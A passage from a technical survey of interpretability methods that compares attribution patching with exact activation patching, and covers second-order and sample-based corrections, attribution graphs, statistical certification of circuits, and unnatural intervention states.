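Reversing the patch produces a different error, an overestimate. At a = 0 the slope is 1, so the gradient estimate for a shift of +2 is 2, more than double the true effect of 0.964. The second-order correction changes nothing because the second derivative at 0 is zero.

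### What Syed and colleagues measured in 2023

Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching estimates with exact activation patching scores for the connections in a small model that completes descriptions of function arguments in Python docstrings. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact scores (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so the estimates were typically about twice as large as the real effects. When the researchers gradually moved one badly overestimated activation from its clean to its corrupted value, the output score rose quickly and then levelled off, as tanh does when its input increases from zero.

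The attribution patching scores still identified circuits well, circuits being the sets of connections that carry out a task. Syed and colleagues kept the highest-scoring connections and compared them with circuits that earlier researchers had found largely by hand. Across three tasks, their method did better overall than Automated Circuit Discovery, a slower procedure that removes connections one at a time by activation patching. Choosing the top connections requires only a roughly correct ranking, so inflation does little harm if it affects most of the scores. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are also imperfect, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with activation patching results.

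They also describe a case in which the gradient contains no information. Some researchers measure a patch's effect by the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's predictions differ with and without the patch. Before any patch, the divergence is zero. This is its minimum, so its gradient is also zero, and attribution patching would give every component a score of exactly zero. Using the logit difference instead avoids this problem.

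### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for important components that attribution patching scores too low. They worried less about inflated scores, because researchers normally patch the top-scoring components anyway and discover the mistake. They found two common reasons why important components score too low.

Attribution patching can be inaccurate when attention is saturated. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position and converts the match scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a head is choosing between two positions, and the first scores 6 points higher. The first position's weight is then 99.75%, and a small change in the scores barely affects it. If a patch lowers the first position's score by 8 points, putting it 2 points behind, its weight falls to 12%.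 The gradient-based estimate is a fall of only 2 percentage points, but the actual fall is 88. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation in total than two ordinary runs of the model.

The other cause is cancellation. A component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is +0.001, a hundred times too small. The proposed fix repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer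 that carries the negative effect reveals the positive one. Cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompt, so the fix helps less when researchers average over many prompts.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues tested approximations of activation patching on Pythia models (open models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters). Attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any other approximation they tried, and their fixes improved it further. They compared only the order of the components, not whether the estimated effects had the right size. Their fixes do not catch every important component, so they also patch random groups of low-scoring components as a check.

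### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang conclude that the error arises mainly in the downstream network, the layers that process the altered activation, rather than in the patched component itself. A neuron in an MLP applies a curved activation function f to its input z, but they found that the error cannot be estimated from the curvature of f alone. Across three model families, the curvature of the output score with respect to a neuron's input was between 2 and 66 times the curvature of f, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on the curvature of f produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

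For attention heads the conclusion is convincing. They patch a head's output, which has no activation function of its own left to pass through, so any nonlinearity must lie further on. For neurons their evidence is weaker. By the chain rule, the curvature of the score with respect to z is

d²M/dz² = M″(f(z)) · f′(z)² + M′(f(z)) · f″(z).

In the error of attribution patching, the neuron's curvature f″ is multiplied by M′, the slope of the score with respect to the neuron's output. M′ differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so a comparison of the error with f″ that leaves out M′ can show almost no correlation, even if the whole error comes from f.

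Their measurements also support this. On Pythia-410M, the gradient estimate had a median error of 35.2% when they patched neurons before the activation function and 4.3% when they patched after it. The downstream network is the same in both cases, so most of the difference must come from the activation function. A researcher can avoid most of the error without extra work by patching neurons after the activation function, and Zhang and Wang recommend plain attribution patching at that point.

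The error also depends on the size of the intervention. In the same model, the median error was 4.1% for attention heads but 45.4% for the residual stream, the running total of what earlier layers have computed at a position. Replacing that total is a much larger intervention than replacing one head's contribution to it.

### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang propose a warning sign that requires no real patches. Their reliability score compares the curvature term with the estimate:

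R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|G|).

Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. If R is close to 0, the curvature term is negligible. If R is about 1, the curvature term is as large as the estimate and could double the estimate or cancel it out.

The score comes with a bound. For any point on the path from a to a + δ, take the change in the second derivatives since a and divide it by the distance from a. Let L be the largest value of this ratio along the path. The remainder Φ(δ) is then at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. It follows that

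(1 − α)R ≤ |E| / |G| ≤ (1 + α)R, where α = L‖δ‖³ / (3|δᵀHδ|).

When α is small, R is nearly equal to the relative error. In the tanh example with a shift from 2 to 0, R is 0.272 / 0.141 = 1.93, which clearly indicates a large error. L is about 0.51 and α about 2.5, so the bound allows an error of up to 6.7 times the estimate, and the actual error is 5.8 times the estimate. But for the shift from 0 to 2, R is zero because the curvature at the starting point is zero, and the estimate is still wrong by a factor of two. A low R therefore doesn't show that a component's estimate is accurate unless something is known about the remainder.

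L is unknown in a real network, so Zhang and Wang estimated it from the curvature at three points along each path. The resulting limit on the remainder is a useful but fallible error bar. It held for 82% of the combinations of component and prompt in GPT-2, an old, small OpenAI model, and for 95% in Google's Gemma-2-2B.

They tested how well the score flags bad estimates, defined as those with a relative error above 50%, on 3,600 measurements from Pythia-410M. A threshold of R > 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates. It caught 89% of the bad ones (recall), and 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (precision). Researchers who patch every flagged component would do 40% of the full audit, and about 3% of the estimates they leave unchecked would be bad.

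The AUROC for the same test was 0.70. A yes-or-no flag with this recall and false alarm rate would have an AUROC of about 0.79, so the finer differences in the score seem to add noise. Much of the reason for the low AUROC is probably components that hardly matter, where a tiny absolute error is a large relative one. When Zhang and Wang split the components into quarters by the size of the shift, the AUROC was above 0.97 in every quarter except the one with the smallest shifts.

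### The Hessian-vector correction

The curvature term can also correct the estimate. Computing the whole Hessian would be impractical, since an activation of 4,096 numbers has a Hessian with almost 17 million entries. The correction needs only the product of the Hessian and δ, which takes one extra backward pass:

1. Compute the gradient g = ∇M(a) and keep the record of how the computer obtained it.
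2. Multiply g by δ, which gives a single number, g·δ.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to a. The result is Hδ.
4. Multiply Hδ by δ, halve the result and add it to the original estimate.

The corrected estimate is G + ½ δᵀHδ, and its error is the remainder Φ(δ). The whole procedure took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching on Pythia-410M.

For large shifts, the multi-step version divides δ into K equal steps, as in the tanh example, and adds up a corrected estimate for each:

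G_K = Σ [∇M(a_k)·δ/K + δᵀH(a_k)δ/(2K²)], for k = 0 to K − 1,

where a_k = a + kδ/K. The bound on the remaining error falls to L‖δ‖³/(6K²), so doubling the number of steps cuts it to a quarter.

Zhang and Wang recommend scoring every component by attribution patching, flagging those with a high R, and correcting only the flagged ones. On one GPT-2 task, they report that this gives 97% of the benefit of correcting every component with 28% of the compute. But computing R already gives δᵀHδ, and half of that is the one-step correction, so the flag saves no compute on that correction. It is more useful for deciding which components should get a five-step correction or activation patching.

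*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead learns the pattern of errors from a small number of real patches.

### Where the correction works

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on three tasks. In the name task, a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and the corrupted prompt swaps a name. In the greater-than task, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" with a later year. In factual recall, it completes a statement of fact. In the last two tasks, the corrupted prompt has a random token in the third position.

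The main measure is the average absolute error on the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects in the model. A score of 50% means that the average error on those five components is half the gap between the highest and lowest true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
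| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

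On the name task, five steps remove more than 80% of the error in GPT-2 and Llama. On factual recall in Llama, they remove less than 10% of it, lowering the error from 53.19% to 48.69% of the range of true effects. That is still too much error for a researcher to say with confidence which heads matter most.

The theory does not explain the failure on factual recall. With five steps instead of one, the bound on the remaining error should fall 25-fold, but the measured error in Llama barely changes. Integrated gradients, an older method, averages the gradient at several points between a and a + δ and becomes exact with enough points. With ten points, it leaves an error of 40.57% on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, almost the same as the five-step correction. Perhaps the score changes so abruptly along the path that five or ten points miss the change. The published figures are also compatible with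 the estimate and the measured effect differing for some reason unrelated to curvature.

On factual prompts with a random token, a one-step correction reduces the median relative error across all attention heads in Gemma-2-2B from 7.4% to 0.8%, but the estimates for the five most important components are still far off. A developer who saw only the median would wrongly think that the correction had solved factual recall.

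A correction can also increase the error. For Pythia-410M on the name task, the one-step correction raises the error from 22.34% to 47.48%, because the shift is so large that curvature at the starting point is misleading. Using three or more steps fixes this. A user could compare the one-step and five-step estimates and distrust them where they disagree. That check would catch the Pythia case but miss the errors on factual recall, where the two estimates agree and both are wrong.

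Speed is the main argument for the correction on larger models. Zhang and Wang estimate that applying integrated gradients separately to each head of a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. The one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours. They tested no model above 9 billion parameters.

### The head ranked 27th

Head 11 in layer 4, one of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, detects repeated words, which helps with the name task because the repeated name is the wrong answer. Activation patching measures its effect at 0.765, the seventh largest in the model. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who patched only the 20 heads it ranked highest would never test this one.

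The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, enough to put the head on the list. Its reliability score is (0.404 − 0.174) / 0.174 = 1.32, far above the threshold of 0.3. The true error is 3.4 times the original estimate, so the score again correctly flags the estimate as unreliable but understates the error. Zhang and Wang report that attribution patching tends to underestimate heads with large activations, because swapping the name then produces a large shift.

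The correction hardly changes the overall ranking of the 144 heads, but it matters near the cut-off, where a small change in rank decides whether anyone examines a head. On the greater-than task in GPT-2, the five highest-scoring heads included 70.1% of the true top five before correction and 83.2% after the five-step correction.

Accurate scores for single components can still be misleading about a group of components. If a researcher patches two heads together, the result also depends on how they interact, which neither head's score includes. Zhang and Wang therefore also used a benchmark that tests whole circuits, and scored connections instead of heads. The five-step version beat the standard gradient methods on both of the benchmark's measures in five of six settings. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the name task, where a variant of integrated gradients scored much higher on one measure.

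### Changing the model so that effects are linear

Researchers can also keep the straight-line formula but change the network they apply it to. Relevance patching, introduced in *RelP* (2025), changes only the backward pass. Like attribution patching, it multiplies the change in activation by a gradient, but it takes that gradient from a replacement model that has the same outputs but different rules for computing gradients (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026).

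A typical rule treats the ratio of a function's output to its input as a constant. For tanh at a = 2, the ratio is 0.964 / 2 = 0.482. When the input shifts from 2 to 0, the rule gives an effect of −2 × 0.482 = −0.964, which is exact only because the shift ends at zero. When the input shifts from 2 to 1, the rule gives −0.482, but the true effect is −0.202.

Relevance patching can estimate activation patching much more accurately than attribution patching does. On the name task in GPT-2 Large, attribution-patching scores for whole MLP outputs had a correlation of only 0.006 with activation patching, which made them useless, while relevance patching reached 0.956. For attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching already reached 0.979, and relevance patching was slightly worse at 0.962.

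### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces part of the forward computation as well, to build an attribution graph. This is a diagram of the steps by which a model reaches its answer to one prompt. The nodes are mostly features, units that respond to a recognisable concept such as a sport or the digit 6. The arrows show how strongly each node influences the next.

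The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs, with a penalty for using many features at once. Each feature takes its input from one layer and contributes to the outputs of all the MLPs from that layer on. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for a given token.

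When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in a small 18-layer model with their best transcoder, the altered model chose the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. To graph a particular prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's version, and add those differences back as constants. They also freeze the attention weights and the divisors in the normalization steps, which rescale activations between layers, at their recorded values.

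On that prompt, the local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and outputs exactly. It is also linear apart from the threshold at which each feature switches on. The influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is a fixed weight. The total input to t is the sum of its incoming arrows.

In an invented example, a "basketball" feature receives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a "Michael Jordan" feature, 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 from a "sport" feature, and −0.1 from the correction constants, for a total of 2.5. Removing the "Michael Jordan" feature lowers the total by exactly 2.0. There is no Taylor error because the features are connected linearly.

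The error now comes from the difference between the replacement and the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the two match only on the given input, because the correction constants are specific to it. Changing an activation also changes attention and normalization in the original model, but the replacement keeps them frozen.

Ameisen and colleagues give examples of what a graph can miss. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(B)" and was active on the correct answer. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depends on which tokens the attention heads attend to, and the method takes attention as given. In another case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled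 spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were correction constants, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source. Transcoders are least accurate on unusual inputs like this one, which are also the inputs for which someone investigating misuse would most want a graph.

The method also takes a lot of compute to set up. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Researchers can then reuse the transcoder for every later graph of that model. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes an open tool, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters, that builds such graphs and runs experiments on them.

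### Checking a graph by intervention

To check a graph, researchers change a feature in the original model and see whether the other features and the output respond as the arrows predict. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a group of related features together, often by reversing the sign of their activations.

The 18-layer model's graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" had two separate paths to "basketball", one from the name and one from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing either group of features sharply lowered the score for "basketball" and had a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the two paths run in parallel. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the total. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed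 the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. However, suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, while the same logic (6 + 6) predicts 92.

On 20 prompts, they also removed each feature in the graph in turn and compared the resulting changes in later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is far from perfect but good enough for choosing which experiments to run first. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical). The differences grew with every layer, and the predicted sizes of the effects became especially unreliable. Claims about two neighbouring features are therefore much safer than claims about a chain that runs through the whole model.

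Some of these checks are easier to pass than they look, because the researchers freeze the attention weights during the intervention, even in the original model. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, a direct arrow between two features is then almost certain to pass, since the experiment repeats the linear calculation that produced the arrow. So only the indirect effects test the graph. If feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically. The useful test is whether C and the word's probability also fall.

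The experimenters also had some freedom in how they intervened. In the case studies, they typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push a feature well below zero before the answer changed. Ordinary activation patching is a stricter test because it lets attention respond. If the model's attention heads shift to other words when the feature changes, a graph's prediction could fail this test even after passing every check with frozen attention.

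## Correcting cheap estimates with a few exact measurements

The second-order correction uses no real patches and leaves large errors on factual recall. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Luyang Zhang, Minxing Zheng and Jialu Wang, October 2026) introduces Guided-AP, which makes a few real patches and uses them to improve the estimates for all the other components. A real patch gives a component's true effect, and therefore the error in its gradient estimate. If other components have similar errors, that measurement helps correct their estimates too.

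### Errors that share a sign

Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that a few components carry most of the total error (four heads accounted for 80% of it in a GPT-2 example). Among the rest, errors on a single prompt often have the same sign, so adding one number to all the estimates can improve many of them. For one prompt and a budget of 256 patches per layer, Guided-AP works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron in the layer with one backward pass.
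2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and pick eight neurons at random from each group. These 64 neurons are the pilot sample.
3. Patch the pilot neurons and take the median of their errors.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates outside the pilot.
5. Use the true effect for every patched neuron, and add the pilot median to every other estimate.

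The method uses the median because a few huge errors would distort a mean. An invented example with five components and a budget of two patches shows the arithmetic.

| Component | Estimate | True effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.50 | +0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.12 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| D | −0.05 | 0.03 | +0.08 |
| E | −0.20 | −0.09 | +0.11 |

Patching the two largest estimates, A and B, leaves a total error of 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.11 = 0.29. Suppose we instead use Guided-AP with one pilot patch, which happens to fall on C, where the error is +0.10. We use the other patch on A. Adding 0.10 to the estimates for B, D and E gives 0.50, 0.05 and −0.10, with errors of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, for a total of 0.05.

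Zhang, Zheng and Wang prove that the net reduction in error equals the reduction from the best possible shift, minus the error added by estimating that shift imperfectly, minus the error added by skipping the checks that the pilot displaced. In the example, the best shift for B, D and E is 0.11, which would cut their total error from 0.31 to 0.04, a reduction of 0.27. Using 0.10 instead adds 0.01, and patching C instead of B adds 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02. The net reduction is 0.27 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.24, which matches the fall from 0.29 to 0.05.

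The pilot is worth running because the errors revealed by patching the largest estimates are not typical of the rest. In the example, the median error of A and B is 0.36, and adding that to the estimates for C, D and E would raise their total error from 0.29 to 0.79. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang tried this shortcut on real models, it increased the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it on the name task in Gemma-2-9B.

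### Results on single prompts

The fair baseline for Guided-AP uses the same computing time to patch more of the neurons with the largest estimates. Compared with this baseline, Guided-AP lowered the average error on Gemma-2-9B's neurons by 17% on the name task, 20% on subject–verb agreement ("the keys are") and 26% on factual completion. It had a lower error on at least 96 of the 100 prompts in each task. On Qwen3-32B, it reduced the error by 14% to 18% while actually patching only 1% of each layer's neurons.

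These percentages are reductions in an error that was already small. On 30 of the name prompts, plain attribution patching had a total error of 1.47% of the total true effect. Extra patching reduced that to 1.29%, and Guided-AP reduced it to 0.95%. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so a researcher who only wants a shortlist gains little. Guided-AP mainly improves the many small estimates, which matters to someone who adds them up or compares them across models.

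Guided-AP was also fast, taking 2.7 seconds per layer on those prompts, compared with 125 for patching every neuron. The five-step second-order correction took 169 seconds for just 256 neurons and left an error of 1.31%, making it slower than patching every neuron and less accurate than Guided-AP. Guided-AP's advantage over extra patching depends on the task. On the name task, extra patching took 16.4 seconds per layer to bring the error below 1%, while Guided-AP took 2.1. On the agreement task, extra patching reached that target with 32 patches in 0.4 seconds, faster than Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.20%.

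### Averages over many prompts

Researchers often want a component's average effect over thousands of prompts. Guided-AP improves estimates of this average by correcting errors that recur across prompts. It patches some heads on 50 calibration prompts, averages each head's errors, and adds that average to the head's mean estimate on new prompts, without any further patching. On factual completion, measuring only 13% to 18% of the heads lowered the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with uncorrected averages. Using the same measurements directly as the heads' average effects, without the gradient estimates, gave 6 to 15 times as much error.

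The calibration takes a fixed amount of compute. Zhang, Zheng and Wang project that it becomes worth that compute after about 500 to 2,700 prompts in the settings where it helps. For a shorter analysis, patching the largest estimates is a better use of the same compute.

On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction made the averages 52% worse, probably because the calibration measurements favoured prompts where a head's estimate was large. Suppose a head's error is +0.3 on the fifth of prompts where its estimate is large and −0.1 on the rest. Its true average error is −0.02, but measuring only the first group would give a correction of +0.3. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. Chance may also have contributed, since the 1,600 measurements averaged only about ten per measured head.

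Choosing which heads to patch on each new prompt requires different information from correcting their estimates. A head whose error is always +0.3 needs no patch, because adding 0.3 fixes it. A head whose error alternates between +0.5 and −0.5 should be patched every time, because its average error is zero and no constant correction helps. Guided-AP therefore fits one model of the signed error to correct the estimates and another of the size of the remaining error to choose which heads to patch.

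Learning where to patch worked less well than correcting averages. Over a projected 10,000 prompts with 16 patches each, learning where to patch beat patching the largest estimates by 12% on the name task in Qwen3-8B, but did 20% worse on factual completion in the same model and 29% worse on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. In the cases where it eventually came out ahead with so few patches, it needed between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts to break even.

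### Random checks for missed components

None of these corrections rules out that an unpatched component is important. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues designed a check for this. They set aside the components that their improved version of attribution patching ranks highest, for example the top 1,024, and repeatedly patch random subsets of the rest, including each component with the same probability p. To estimate a component's effect, they subtract the average effect of the subsets that exclude it from the average effect of the subsets that include it. Each run provides evidence about every remaining component, which keeps the compute manageable.

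A statistical test then turns each difference into an upper bound. If the difference for some neuron is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, its true effect is below about 0.043 with 99% confidence. The largest bound over all the remaining components limits how important any missed component can be, and it tightens with more runs. In one test with a sizeable missed component, the bound settled near that component's true effect fairly early, while in another test without one, it kept falling. When researchers average over many prompts, the check takes much less compute than patching the top 1,024 components on every prompt.

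The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up. Suppose patching either of two heads alone does nothing, but patching both changes the score by 1. With p = 0.05, each head appears to have an effect of 0.05, because the other head is in the same subset one time in twenty. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues show that this bias equals p times the sum of the component's interactions with the others, so it is lower when subsets are small. The test also assumes approximately normal data. This tended to hold in the cases they inspected, and they suggest a slower resampling test for cases where it doesn't.

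### Prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians have long combined many cheap predictions with a few true measurements. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the idea to predictions from any machine-learning model. Suppose the goal is the average of an expensive quantity Y. A model f predicts Y from cheap information X, and there are N cases with only a prediction and n cases with both a prediction and a true measurement. The estimate is

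θ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃_j) − (1/n) Σ [f(X_i) − Y_i],

where the first sum runs over the N unmeasured cases and the second over the n measured ones. The first term is the average prediction. The second, called the rectifier, is the predictions' average error, which the formula subtracts. The 95% confidence interval is

θ ± 1.96 √(σ²_(f−Y)/n + σ²_f/N),

where σ²_(f−Y) is the variance of the prediction errors and σ²_f the variance of the predictions. Without predictions, the interval would be ±1.96 √(σ²_Y/n). The predictions therefore help when their errors vary much less than Y does.

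Suppose a researcher wants to measure one head's average effect over a large set of prompts, and has gradient estimates for 10,000 prompts and real patches for another 200. The estimates average 0.50. On the 200 patched prompts, the estimates exceed the patched effects by an average of 0.08, so the corrected average is 0.42. If the standard deviation is 0.30 for the true effects, 0.28 for the estimates and 0.10 for the errors, the interval is ±0.015. The 200 patches alone would give an interval of ±0.042, and it would take about 1,560 patches to reach ±0.015 without the estimates.

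The guarantee holds however accurate the predictions are, provided that the measured and unmeasured cases come from the same distribution and the model was not trained on them. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give versions for some kinds of distribution shift. Guided-AP uses the same formula to correct averages, but it loses the guarantee because it does not choose its measured cases at random. Patching the same number of heads on randomly chosen prompts would restore the guarantee but give fewer measurements where the errors are largest.

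Bad predictions can make the basic estimate worse than using no predictions. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, tuned on the data, that moves between ignoring the predictions and using them fully. In *Predictions as Surrogates*, Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026) use the measured cases to learn how the true outcome depends on the prediction. In large samples, their estimate is never less precise than one based on the true measurements alone. They also show that the problem is formally the same as that of surrogate outcomes in medicine. Unlike with the heart-rhythm drugs, someone here measures the true outcome in a random subset of the cases in question, so the surrogate doesn't have to satisfy Prentice's capture condition, and a bad surrogate only makes the interval wider.

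A few exact measurements can correct the average but not the individual estimates. Even if a corrected average of 0.42 is accurate, the estimate for any particular prompt can be badly wrong. For a gate that acts on single requests, the exact measurements give a reliable error rate but don't improve its decisions.

### Certifying the result of an intervention

Exact measurements also have sampling error, and researchers often look at their results while an experiment is running. Someone who computes a 95% interval after 100, 500 and 1,000 patches, and stops when it looks favourable, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) applies confidence sequences to this problem. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each test, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the researcher can stop at any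 time without losing that guarantee.

The simplest version spreads the permitted 5% of error over all possible stopping times. After n tests with scores between 0 and 1, the interval is the average score plus or minus

b = √(ln(2/δ_n) / 2n), where δ_n = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²).

After 2,000 tests, b is 0.070. A tighter version uses an imaginary gambler, who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each new score against a candidate value m for the true average. After n scores the capital is

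K_n(m) = Π [1 + λ_t(Y_t − m)],

where Y_t is the score in test t and λ_t is a bet that the gambler sets before seeing it. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching a capital of 20 is at most 5%. The interval contains every m against which the gambler has not yet reached 20. When the scores vary little, wrong values of m drop out quickly.

Asiaee tested proposed circuits for the name task in GPT-2. Each test restored a circuit's heads from the clean prompt and measured what share of the clean behaviour returned. For a 13-head circuit, the average was 97.2%. The betting method needed 102 tests to certify that the true average was at least 90%, and 357 to certify that it was at least 95%. The simpler method needed 1,875 tests to certify 90% and could not certify 95% within 2,000.

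A researcher can also run more of the tests that seem likely to fail, and avoid biasing the result by giving those tests less weight. In an experiment on a network that reads handwritten digits, this raised the number of tests needed for certification from 64 to 131, so the method is better suited to finding counterexamples than to certification. Someone who scans many circuits and reports the best must also divide the 5% among them.

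A certificate applies only to the kinds of intervention used in the test. In the digit network, a simplified version with half the units of one layer agreed with the original 99% of the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of receiving its value from another image. At a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69%. The score for GPT-2 is capped at 100%, so a patch that overshoots the clean behaviour counts as a perfect recovery. A circuit of only three heads received the 90% certificate almost as quickly as the one with 13. As Asiaee says, the method makes the estimate reliable but cannot show that the explanation is right.

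### Unnatural states and hidden pathways

All these methods use activation patching as the ground truth. But a patch can put the model into a state that no real prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They also measured such departures for three common techniques in real models. Patching in a whole activation from another prompt avoids this problem, but no real prompt may produce that activation together with the rest of the network's state.

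Some departures from natural activations are harmless because the next layer ignores them. Others activate parts of the network that play no role on natural inputs. In a small worked example, Grant and colleagues add the average difference between classes A and B to an activation from class B, and the network's answer changes to A as expected. In one of the two cases, the whole change comes from a unit that is inactive on every natural input of either class, so the experiment would seem to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't use on natural inputs.

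Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested ways to detect interventions that depend on a hidden pathway to succeed. They planted hidden pathways, inactive on every test prompt, in four language models and ran 1.4 million interventions. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. An obvious warning sign, the distance between the patched activation and the nearest natural ones, had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 on a pronoun task, worse than guessing. A better test restricts later neurons to the ranges they show on natural prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

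Optimization makes the problem worse. Liu and Chen trained an intervention to produce the desired answer in a model with easily visible planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of the intervention's successes came mainly through those pathways.

It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one task, but only for a trained intervention that had to avoid the direction the model normally uses. These results are reassuring for ordinary patching, although the check would miss most pathways that keep neurons within their natural ranges.

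Researchers who rely on patching can partly answer this objection. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares interventions at two neighbouring positions in the text. The interventions moved the activations about equally far from their original values at both positions but strongly affected the model's stated confidence at only one, so general disruption cannot explain the effect. The comparison doesn't rule out a hidden pathway specific to that position, and Liu and Chen's results suggest that distance is a poor way to look for one. Grant and colleagues trained interventions to stay close to natural activations. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the departures without loss of accuracy, but they warn that smaller departures do not rule out an active hidden pathway.

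### Mechanisms that single patches cannot tell apart

Even with perfectly natural patches, different mechanisms can fit every result from patching one component at a time, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. Suppose head A feeds head B, each output is a single number, both are 0 on the clean prompt, and B normally copies A. The score might equal a + b, or it might equal a + b + a(b − a). The extra term vanishes if the researcher patches only B, because a stays at 0, and also if the researcher patches only A, because B copies A and so b = a. The two formulas give different scores only when the researcher sets both outputs. For example, with a = 1 and b = 3, the scores are 4 and 6.

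The number of such invisible terms grows quickly with the number of heads. A cubic formula in two variables has 10 coefficients. If the connection between the heads is linear, single patches can determine only 7 independent combinations of them, which leaves 30% undetermined. With five heads, single patches can determine 16 combinations of 56 coefficients, which leaves 71% undetermined.

Two extra runs per state can settle whether B's effect changes when A does. Write Y(a, b) for the score with both outputs forced to given values. The test computes

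T = Y(a, b) − Y(a, 0) − Y(0, b) + Y(0, 0).

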